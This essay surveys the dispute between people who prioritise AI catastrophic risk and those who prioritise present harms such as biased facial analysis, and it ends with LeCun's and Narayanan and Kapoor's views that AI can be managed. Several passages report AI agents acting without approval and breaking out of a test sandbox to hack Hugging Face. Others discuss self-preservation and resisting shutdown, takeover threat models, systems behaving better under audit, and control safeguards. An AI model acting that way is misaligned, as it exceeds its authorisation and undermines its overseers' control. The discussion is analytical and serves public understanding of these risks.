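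Russell now makes a bolder claim. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that observation had shown AI systems to have "a very strong self-preservation instinct". The argument implies that a system will resist shutdown when resisting serves some other goal, but it doesn't require or predict an instinct. Experiments and investigations of incidents such as those of 2026 can test whether real systems behave this way.

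The premise about competition has support from leaders of the competing companies. Russell describes the heads of the leading companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down, but any company that slows alone loses ground. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, reports Russell's remark that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did.

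Customers face the same pressure. A firm that pays people to check every decision its AI makes has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". Russell described how office workers, companies and governments might delegate a little more each year until people had lost the skills to take the work back. This gradual handover does not depend on instrumental convergence, the most disputed premise, so rejecting that premise is not enough to dismiss loss of control.

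Bengio accepts that competition is dangerous but doesn't think companies are helpless. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026. "They can." He called the race the product of the companies' own choices.

The last premise is why advocates don't want to rely on trial and error. After an air crash, investigators find the fault and airlines repair the other planes. That method fails if an AI system has spread to computers nobody can locate, or if it controls the institutions that would have to act. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and anyone who tries to stop them, including the American president, is as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. The argument depends on the possibility of a single failure like this,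 although most AI failures would be nothing like it.

The five premises describe how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is, so two people could accept them all and still disagree over whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### Misuse by people

A person could also cause a catastrophe with an AI system that does exactly what it is told. This would take a capable system and someone who wants to do harm, so the risk would remain even if every doubt about instrumental convergence turned out to be right. Making systems more obedient does not remove this risk, because an obedient system will also obey a terrorist unless its developers teach it to refuse.

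Russell told the news agency AFP, in a story carried as Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, that existential fears do not concern current systems, and that he thought human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack, was the greater risk for the next year or two. In his conversation with Gilman, he gave the example of hackers who black out a whole country or paralyse its banks and payments for weeks, causing deaths as hospitals and deliveries of medicine stop working. He also described an engineered pathogen, which would still require human help at present. To illustrate the scale, he compared Chernobyl's roughly 4,000 deaths with COVID's roughly 20 million.

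Both examples count as catastrophes, though neither comes close to extinction. Someone who finds a machine takeover far-fetched could therefore put catastrophic risk first on these grounds alone. Bengio warned the Security Council about both misuse and loss of control, as well as a third threat, the concentration of power, which DAIR had accused the pause letter of ignoring.

### What a small probability is worth

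Advocates compare a possible catastrophe with a harm already happening by multiplying the number of people the catastrophe would kill by its probability, which gives the expected number of deaths. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, applied the same arithmetic to prevention. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He had joined an advisory panel for a new safety institute while unsure how worried he should be. His figure would be far larger if it included future generations, but it counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on longtermism, which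 DAIR blamed for the alarm.

The calculation then depends on the probability, which nobody can find by counting. An engineer auditing hiring software can run ten thousand pairs of CVs and report how often the scores differ, but there is no comparable record of civilisations that built advanced AI. Christiano told his audience that he knew of no quantitative model and no comparable class of events, and that any figure was someone's subjective opinion. Hinton said on the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific". Expected deaths are ten thousand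 times higher at a probability of 1 per cent than at one in a million, and engineers currently have no experiment that could show which figure is closer.

One objection to ranking risks by probability times harm is that anyone can claim the whole budget by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction still comes to eight expected deaths, and counting trillions of future people would raise that to thousands. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging".

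Advocates reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Besides Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10 per cent. In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. Few people would board an aircraft with odds like these of crashing, so taking them seriously does not require unusual philosophical assumptions.

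The reply is a good answer to the charge that any story would do, but it doesn't make the numbers more reliable. The numbers also measure different things. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die in a takeover, so multiplying his 15 per cent by 8 billion would give too high a figure.

Some sceptics suspect that people in the industry exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Russell rejects this in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He points out that Altman was warning about extinction before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, Alan Turing already expected machines to take control. That is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, though the people giving them could still be wrong about the probabilities.

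Applying the calculation to a single project instead of the whole problem brings back the difficulty of tiny, unmeasurable probabilities, this time in the estimate of what the research achieves. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, which is 400 million expected deaths. The second engineer's research would save 40,000 lives in expectation if it removed one ten-thousandth of that risk, but less than one if it removed one part in a billion.

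The effect could even be negative. Christiano's training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements to steer a model towards the answers they want. It also helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT set off the race he now wants to slow. A probability of several per cent is a strong reason for society to spend a lot of money on the problem, but a much weaker reason to put one particular project before the hiring audit. However, the field has few researchers, which makes an extra one more likely to find something useful.

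### Whether to build carefully or stop

People who put catastrophic risks first disagree about whether anyone should build frontier models. Anthropic says that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. A company at the frontier can also study the most capable systems directly and show competitors that they can take precautions and still compete. On this view, Hubinger can work at Anthropic and think that AI may well kill everyone without contradicting himself, provided he believes the company makes that outcome less likely.

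Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think even a careful company would produce the same disaster. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally for superhuman AI made with present methods. According to a summary in International Business Times, they argue that developers train neural networks rather than design them part by part, so they cannot inspect what a system is planning. They also argue that the goals specified in training will not remain the ones that matter once the system can rewrite itself. Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, put it more mildly to the broadcaster TVW in November 2026, saying of superintelligent AI that "we don't know how to do that safely".

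In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hundreds of public figures signed, including five Nobel laureates. The statement was narrower than the institute's pause letter because it covered only superintelligence, but it set no date for lifting the ban.

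Much of this dispute is about whether lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Those who want to build carefully expect to find failures in each generation of models and correct them before the next. Those who want to stop expect the first system capable of overpowering people to fail in a way that earlier systems could not have revealed, when it would be too late to correct. They also disagree about whether a ban could hold. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier is stronger if some countries would ignore a ban. It largely disappears if governments could enforce one, as Amodei and Hassabis seem to accept when they say they would stop if everyone did.

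Several of the most prominent advocates do not fit neatly on either side. Russell told NDTV that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants "a barrier across the track" that a company can pass only after showing that its system is safe, as aircraft makers and drug companies must. Bengio wants licences and proof of safety before training as well as before release. If no company could prove its system safe, such rules would stop frontier development even without an explicit ban.

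Bengio also founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer models away from commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that it started with $30 million from donors, and The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reported that Canada and Germany added C$300 million in September 2026. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would advance knowledge and monitor other systems without acting as an agent. If it works, it would avoid instrumental convergence, since a system that pursues no goals in the world has no use for survival or money.

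Hinton expects machines to have goals and wants developers to make them "really care about us", as a mother cares for a child. International Business Times' *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that this is a theory and that nobody has demonstrated how to do it. His plan requires developers to solve the problem of specifying goals, but the argument for loss of control rests on the claim that they are failing to solve it.

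Christiano estimates that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He calls the available fixes promising but partial, and thinks developers should probably slow down now so that they have the security and institutions to stop later if necessary. McLean found no agreement on strategy when he asked safety researchers what mistakes their movement had made. Some named its support for the leading AI companies, and others named its campaign for a pause.

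## The case for putting present harms first

People who put present harms first usually point to particular products and the people those products have injured. They include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. In the league's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, Buolamwini calls the people she works for "the excoded", meaning people harmed by AI.

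Four arguments support putting present harms first. Researchers have documented these harms, while catastrophes caused by AI are still speculative. The harms fall mainly on people with little power to object. Identifiable companies are responsible, and courts, regulators and customers can hold them to account now. Finally, institutions that cannot correct today's systems are unlikely to control stronger ones. Someone who expects AI to escape human control could reject the claim that catastrophes are speculative and still accept the argument about institutions.

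### Gender Shades

Buolamwini's study of facial analysis is their clearest case, because readers can follow it from a design choice to changes in the products. It grew out of her master's thesis at MIT, which she began after face-detection systems had trouble with her face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The programs did not identify anyone, although people often describe the study as a test of face recognition.

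Developers chose to test and compare such software on shared collections of photographs, in which most of the people were lighter-skinned: 79.6 per cent in one widely used collection and 86.2 per cent in another. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4 per cent of the first, which came from the US government, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95 per cent overall.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong. Random guessing would get about 50 percent wrong.

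| Company | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |

In 2017 darker-skinned women were 21 per cent of the faces but accounted for more than 60 per cent of each program's mistakes. Bad photographs do not explain the difference, because the South African portraits were of consistently good quality and showed people of many skin types, and on those Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women. The cause is less certain, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru thought the programs might have been reacting to face shapes or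 styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data, rather than to skin colour itself.

A wrong guess about someone's sex may be no more than an insult, and Buolamwini and Gebru were more worried that police use of related software could lead to false accusations. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and barred its police from arresting anyone on a software match alone. Matching two photographs is a different task from guessing sex, but the software had a similar flaw. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

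The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. IBM released a new version of its software within about two months of being told, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, another computer scientist, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had improved most on darker-skinned women, and their overall accuracy had also risen. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did much worse.

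That comparison suggests that publicity worked, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving as well. The new versions might also do less well on ordinary snapshots than on official portraits. IBM's attempt to fix the problem created another, because it built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr without the subjects' consent. In June 2020, during protests over racism in policing, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law regulating it.

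### Evidence of harm, and who bears it

Some people outside the ethics community also argue that documented harms should come first. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues make this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. One of the four is a vice-president at Google, and the other three work at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. They point to rigorous studies of existing harms and to remedies already proposed. They argue that unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone looks, until planning around a forecast becomes impractical. They would continue some research on extinction but would not make it a global priority.

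Their argument is strong on what a given amount of money will achieve, because a second audit can show whether a gap has closed. It is weaker as a way to rank dangers, because a catastrophe that has never happened has no victims to count, however probable it is. Some risks that used to be speculative have also now been documented. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had gone online and acted without approval. Swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face. None of these incidents came close to causing extinction.

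The argument about power is moral, so better forecasts would not settle it. Buolamwini and Gebru cited an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that police were more likely to stop African Americans and run their faces through recognition software. The software was therefore used most on people who were among those it worked worst for. Buolamwini asked whether anyone would have accepted such failure rates for a different group.

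The poorly paid workers behind AI systems, many of them in poorer countries, are another example. Gebru, whose institute studies them, told TIME that many people like to imagine AI as a sentient machine with no humans involved, which she called "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) lists these workers' hidden "ghost work" among the ways the industry dehumanises people.

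When Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the risks Gebru had written about, he answered that machines replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) objects to treating one kind of person as the whole of humanity, so that harm to that person counts as a catastrophe and harm to Black people counts as bias. Silva used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 per cent of the safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

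The sorting method produces some of that contrast. Every paper got one label, and Silva's definitions put research on discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about race could hardly be labelled safety. The method less easily explains why 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Most of the field therefore measures models and seldom studies the people they affect.

Max Tegmark has replied that the other issues will no longer matter "once we're all extinct". He is right that concern for the worst-off does not justify ignoring something that would kill them along with everyone else. But that concern is a reason not to ask them to put up with a harm that engineers know how to fix, in return for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

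### Companies and institutions

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already called it a marketing term in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. On this view, a hiring filter and a chatbot have little in common apart from the label, and it makes more sense to ask what each product does, who sells it and whom it harms when it fails. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has long argued that only a few companies have the data and computing power to build the largest systems. She regards this concentration as a danger, but it also means regulators have only a few companies to question.

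A lawsuit in Florida shows how this kind of accountability can work for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. The defendants argued that the American constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech.

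On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia sue over defects in the app's design, though not over the ideas its characters expressed. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

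To bring her case, Garcia had to identify a product, a company and an injury, but she did not need a theory of machine intelligence. Her case also shows the limits of relying on the courts, since it began only after a boy had died, and no jury decided whether the app was to blame.

The argument about institutions is that companies' past conduct gives people reason to distrust them. A company that will not fix software that fails one group a third of the time has given people little reason to trust it with a system that might resist correction. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, wrote that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. *Gender Shades* gives some grounds for optimism, because three companies fixed much of the problem within months, but they did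 so after outsiders had tested their products and published the results.

If outside pressure is what works, correcting today's products should give societies practice that helps with later ones. Independent testing and the power to take a product off the market would help against both kinds of danger, and Bristow and colleagues found that the two camps already support many of the same policies. Richards and colleagues make a similar point about manipulation. Nobody can predict how a superintelligent machine would deceive people, but governments can start teaching people now to recognise today's AI-assisted scams.

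However, the argument about power partly undermines this one. If institutions neglect biased software because its victims have little influence, they might act much faster on a danger that also threatened ministers and shareholders. Their poor record on discrimination would then be weaker evidence of how they would handle loss of control. The two tasks also differ technically, because safety researchers worry that an advanced system could recognise an audit and behave better during it, which a face classifier cannot do.

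### "Schism" and TESCREAL

In July 2023 Bender objected to journalists describing a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, she wrote that the word implies "something that once was a whole and now is broken apart". She thought this was ahistorical because the two had never been a whole. She also thought the framing obscured important research.

The history mostly supports her, since the two fields had separate origins. The strongest evidence against her is the open letter of 2015 and the friendly remarks about fairness research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year later, but these show only that people were on good terms, not that they formed a single community. The fields are certainly separate now. *Closing the Gap*, by the blogger bradleclerc, reports that a network analysis by Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaboration stays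 inside one community or the other. The links between the two would disappear without the 1 per cent of authors who do most to connect them.

Bender's point matters because the word "schism" suggests a quarrel between equals who ought to reconcile. If the ethics community was never part of the other group, it has no duty to reunite, and journalists have no reason to present every finding about bias as one side of a debate about extinction.

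Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, went further in a 2024 paper about why companies want to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these movements hope to enhance human beings, create superhuman minds or settle space, while others try to improve people's reasoning or do as much good as possible. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

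Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without stating them, but objects that it groups together people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky would stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that the real disagreement with Torres is over facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years.

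Brennan probably gives too little weight to values, which can divide people whose forecasts agree. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, and fairness researchers use those methods without endorsing eugenics. The history that Gebru and Torres describe is a good reason to ask whose interests a plan for AGI serves, but it isn't evidence about whether a capable system would resist being switched off.

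### What fixing bias would leave undone

Some engineers object that calls for justice are hard to turn into requirements they can implement. "Be fair" is not a clear requirement, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Reporting error rates separately for each group is a clear one, and *Gender Shades* showed that companies can meet it.

Software that a government uses to flag fraudulent benefit claims can perform equally well in two districts by some measures and still wrongly flag honest people more often in one of them. Suppose each district has 1,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent in the first and 50 in the second. In both districts, the software catches 80 per cent of the fraud, and 80 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent. In the first district, it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 40 of the 800 honest ones, so it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. In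 the second, it flags 40 fraudulent claims and 10 of the 950 honest ones, or about 1 per cent of honest people.

As long as the fraud rates differ, no adjustment can make all three measures equal unless the software catches no fraud or never flags an honest claim. Someone has to choose which measure to leave unequal, and cannot work that out from the data alone. The data may also be misleading, since the first district may only appear to have more fraud because inspectors looked harder there.

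Fairness researchers would reply that choices like this exist whether or not anyone makes them openly, and that the people whose claims are at stake should have a say. They also point out that some remedies are not engineering requirements. A more accurate face-recognition system can make it easier for police to track people, so a city may reasonably decide it doesn't want one. Bristow and colleagues think social problems are much harder to solve than technical ones, but observe that the ethics community is the more confident that developers can do something about the problems it studies.

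The safety community's main objection is that even eliminating present harms entirely would not address loss of control. Even if a hiring system treated every group equally, its successor could still pursue goals its developers never intended. Bristow and colleagues report the worry that working only on algorithmic harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

The comparison assumes that the ship is going to sink, which is what the two sides disagree about. But the objection is correct about bias audits, and better institutions would only partly answer it. Gebru and Torres answer it more directly by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a system that does everything. Screening job applications is a defined task, but answering any question a user types is not. Applied strictly, their rule would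 prevent companies from building frontier models. That would achieve much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want, even though Gebru and Torres reject almost everything else the two believe.

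## The case that catastrophe is unlikely and AI can be managed like other technology

Engineers who reject existential risk differ on whether to put present harms first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to putting them first. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he dismissed predictions of extinction by 2030 and wrote that AI was already causing harm, and that constant talk of the end of the world had made that harm worse. Yann LeCun agrees with him about extinction but is much more optimistic about the technology. Angelo (2026) quotes him as saying that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions, and that AI is another set of tools to make people more efficient.

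Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades. Their case depends on how people adopt AI, while LeCun's depends mostly on how machines work, so a flaw in one would not weaken the other.

### LeCun and Ng: why a clever machine need not take over

LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions*, his 2026 conversation with James Manyika of Google, that he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every domain. But he doubts that language models will reach that level, or that a machine that did reach it would escape human control.

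A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun thinks an intelligent system has to ignore such detail and predict the rest, as physicists do when they predict a gas's pressure from its temperature without tracking each molecule. A system with a simplified "world model" like this could imagine an action, predict the result, and search for a series of actions that reaches a goal. He says language models manage only a primitive version of that search, by generating many answers and picking the best. They also fail on questions that their training did not cover.

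Knees and Holtermann report in *The entire industry is digging the same trench* (2026) that this opinion was one reason Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. He told them he didn't see language models as dangerous because he didn't consider them intelligent. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised about €890 million to build world models, so he has a financial interest in being right.

An AI system could do harm without understanding anything, just as a computer virus can shut down a hospital. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026) reports that LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters because an AI system would need that skill to break into other computers.

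LeCun's argument about control would apply even to much more capable machines. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026) summarises his view that the drive to dominate comes from biology, not intelligence, so being cleverer would not by itself make a machine want to be in charge. A chess program, for instance, can beat any human player but has no drive to dominate people. LeCun would give machines objectives together with guardrails, meaning limits that every plan has to respect. A warehouse robot moving a crate would reject any route that brought its arm too close to a worker, however much time the route saved. He says "we will still be their boss", comparing future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist directing them.

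But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on ambition, and LeCun's proposed machine would be better than a chatbot at finding steps towards a goal. If avoiding shutdown helps to get the crate moved, the search may well find a way to do so unless a guardrail prevents it. Engineers would have to anticipate each such route, or express a general rule like "never resist your operators" in terms the machine can measure. LeCun may be right that engineers can solve this, but his view is a forecast, because nobody has built a machine of this kind with anything like human abilities.

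LeCun and Andrew Ng think there is plenty of time. Ng's comparison of AI catastrophe to overpopulation on Mars implies that little useful work can be done until the problem is closer. LeCun said in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over. He also said that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. His opponents could use that comparison too, since Stuart Russell wants frontier models to face the same kind of checks as aircraft.

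LeCun would regulate what people do with AI but not research. Ng made the same distinction in his newsletter in 2024, pointing out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The distinction is harder to defend when the trouble starts during a company's own tests, as it did when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents were doing exactly what the company had asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test software.

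*When the attacker is an AI agent*, from the security software company Sophos, gives the obvious reply that OpenAI had authorised a test in a sandbox, not an intrusion into another company, and that the model did not distinguish between the two. LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents, but most of what safety researchers have been warning about is agents pursuing their assigned goals by unauthorised means. LeCun also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them to contain more capable agents.

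### The argument for open models

LeCun is more worried about who controls AI. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control" was the biggest danger, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. If most people get their news and answers from an AI assistant, the owners of three or four assistants will have more influence than any newspaper owner ever did. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Other companies, universities and governments could then build their own assistants.

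He also thinks secrecy slows research down. In his conversation with Manyika, he argued that scientists publish so that other people can catch their mistakes, and that no small team working in secret will solve a problem as hard as human-level AI. He accepted that safety might justify keeping more research private, but warned that anyone who does so will fall behind.

Hugging Face's own investigation of the July attack gave his side some practical evidence. According to depthfirst's *2026: The Year Cyberattacks Became Autonomous*, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with AI models hosted by other firms, but their requests triggered the models' safety restrictions, so they finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model, on their own computers. Attackers did not have this problem, since they can use models with the restrictions removed. The example comes from a security firm with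 products to sell. It could also support giving trusted defenders special access to closed models.

LeCun suspects the motives of those who disagree with him. When Anthropic warned in 2025 of a cyberattack that used AI, he told an American senator that "people who want regulatory capture" were playing him (Fortune, 2025). Regulatory capture here means that a leading company encourages strict rules because smaller rivals, and developers who give their models away, could not afford to comply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their employees from voicing it, and that the most worried employees would not keep having to resign to speak. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but a weaker one to the charge of capture, since a company can sincerely fear AI and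 still benefit from rules that hurt its competitors.

Openness also has commercial backers. Mark Zuckerberg argued in an August 2026 manifesto that concentrated control was a bigger danger than the risks others were warning about. Financial Express noted that Meta's strategy of supporting open models might have influenced him.

The most serious objection to open models is that nobody can take them back. A company that hosts its model can suspend a user, correct a fault overnight or switch the model off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of these things, and users can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. If a model gave real help with making a pathogen, the developer could only decline to release the next one. Even if closed models only delay the spread of the necessary knowledge, as supporters of open models usually argue, a six-month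 delay is useful if defenders use the time to fix their software or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models whose abilities are already widely available, and it gets weaker as models become more dangerous.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, though they doubted that it would get the point across. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called extinction a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were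 studying it.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that people confuse progress in AI methods with progress in what AI does to the world. Before a new method affects the world, it has to become a product, people have to start using it, and then organisations have to change how they work. The examples in the table come from the slides for Narayanan's talk of the same name.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
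|---|---|---|
| Methods: researchers make AI more capable | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Applications: developers build products | An AI code editor | Making a product reliable takes far longer than making it work once |
| Early adoption: people start to use them | Individuals making simple apps | Habits, training and the cost of mistakes |
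| Adaptation: organisations and customs change | Software tailored to each person | Firms have to reorganise, which can take decades |

Safety is one reason for delay. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it.

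Organisations also take time to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Some kinds of learning are also slow because they require experience in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have needed more than two decades because each round of improvement had to take place on real roads.

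This is convincing about hospitals and factories, but much less so about AI companies, which can use a new model before any customer does. Their main product is software, which a program can often test without anyone getting hurt, so their situation is more like AlphaZero's than a car company's. Paul Christiano expects AI systems to take over much of the research on their successors, and that research doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection. They expected AI research to be automated gradually, and said that faster progress in methods would not change their conclusion because the risks come mainly from putting AI to use. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before anyone had put them to use.

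*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a different objection, that a slow change can still be a change in kind. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but someone still has to show that an effective response exists.

### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system is capable of from its power, meaning how much it can change in the world. The safety community largely expects very capable systems to gain power whatever people do, so it concentrates on giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining that power.

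An AI agent that pays a company's invoices could be given access only to the accounts it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. Any payment above £10,000 could wait for an accountant's approval. A much simpler program could stop everything if the number of payments suddenly jumped, and the bank could reverse a payment for 24 hours. All of these safeguards would work without anyone knowing what goal the agent has really learned. The two authors don't want people to approve every action, because reviewers would soon approve everything without looking, or their firm would lose business to a less careful one.

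Such limits would fail against an agent that could talk the accountant into anything. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They want tests in which people lose something by being persuaded. They discount one in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because researchers can hardly run an experiment in which people do themselves serious harm.

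They also expect customers and regulators to punish carelessness. Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the self-driving car industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample, because it is hard to prove what harm a product caused and regulators were slow to act. An AI agent that damages another company's systems leaves evidence, much as a car crash does. If a chatbot gradually makes people worse informed, the harm is harder to prove, as it is with social media.

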